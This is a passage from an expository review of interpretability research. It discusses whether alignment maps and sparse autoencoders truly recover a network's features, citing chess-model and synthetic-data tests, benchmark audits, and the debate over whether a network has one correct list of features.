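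Whether this is one concept or two depends on whether its definition includes position. Either way, a researcher who stops at the first vector that works would miss part of how the network represents toxicity. Wattenberg and Viégas present the mechanism as plausible and leave open how much real networks use it.

### Maps with no restrictions

Distributed alignment search can only rotate activations before it swaps coordinates. A more flexible map could find curved representations, but Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to any network.

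A contrived algorithm shows how this can happen. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions correctly. The algorithm's first variable is whether the prompt contains an even number of e's. Its second is whether that yes or no matches the correct answer to the prompt. Together they determine the correct answer, so changing only the first should reverse the answer.

Different prompts almost surely have different activations, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the prompt that produced an activation and looks up the values of both variables. To change the first variable, it finds another prompt with the desired pair of values and inserts that prompt's activation. The network then gives the predicted answer, so every swap succeeds even if the network never counts the letter e.

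A successful match is evidence about the network only if the map is too limited to produce the match by itself. One way to limit the map is to require it to be linear, but a linear map would miss a curved representation. Nobody has a general rule for how much flexibility to allow.

### Networks with known features

Board games allow a partial check, because their rules define many properties that a network might represent. Shi and colleagues review a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of a transformer trained on records of chess games. The study uses two measures: coverage, which is how well individual latents identify properties of the board, and reconstruction, which is how well high-precision latents together recover the board's state.

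| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoders, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The latents contained much of what the network had learned about the board, but single latents often didn't match single properties. A good reconstruction score can also be misleading. An early layer scored 0.52, but only 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares. Those pieces are easy to guess without following the game.

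Artificial data allow a complete check, but the result depends on how researchers generate the data. In the study that found recovery rates of 7–9%, some features were much more common than others, and autoencoders mostly recovered the common ones. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered 0.03%. Researchers can't apply any single recovery rate from such tests to a language model.

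Known features can also reveal faults in the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), whose audit Shi and colleagues summarise, found that autoencoders could score above 0.99 on a standard probing test while the average cosine similarity between their vectors and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 (angles of about 56 to 38 degrees). On a test of removing misleading correlations, the true features with exactly the right strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

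Similar doubts apply to scores on real language models. The researchers who ran the tests on artificial data also trained autoencoders on real activations, with some of the autoencoders' vectors frozen at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But an autoencoder with frozen random vectors did much worse than trained ones on a test that required a few latents to control a known behaviour of GPT-2. A high score is therefore more informative when random vectors can't achieve it.

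When a method is tested on known features, failure is better evidence of how it will perform on language models than success is. If it misses features even in data built to suit its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it when features are nested, correlated and unknown. Success shows only that the method works on data that suits it.

### More than one legitimate description

Some researchers doubt that there must be one correct list of features. A list of 100 combinations could be the right one for testing whether a network handles every kind of object properly. Programmers similarly test a program by dividing its inputs into cases it should handle alike, without claiming that the program has a variable for each case. For facts that a model can only memorise, such as celebrities' birthdays, a separate feature for each fact may be the most accurate description.

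Latents can often be broken down further, too. Shi and colleagues describe work by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 vectors of an existing one. The second autoencoder explained about 55% of the variance in those vectors with 2,304 new latents, using about four per vector. This suggests that many of the original latents were combinations, though the test covered only the vectors, not how the model used them.

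Nelson and colleagues take the stricter view that if mechanistic interpretability seeks a network's true mechanism, two different candidates can't both be right. The two views conflict only when someone presents a list of features as the network's own variables. The claim that a network treats all red squares alike can be true whether it has one variable for red squares or separate variables for colour and shape. The difference matters when the network first receives a purple triangle as input, because a researcher who has only the list of combinations has no latent to use in predicting the network's response.
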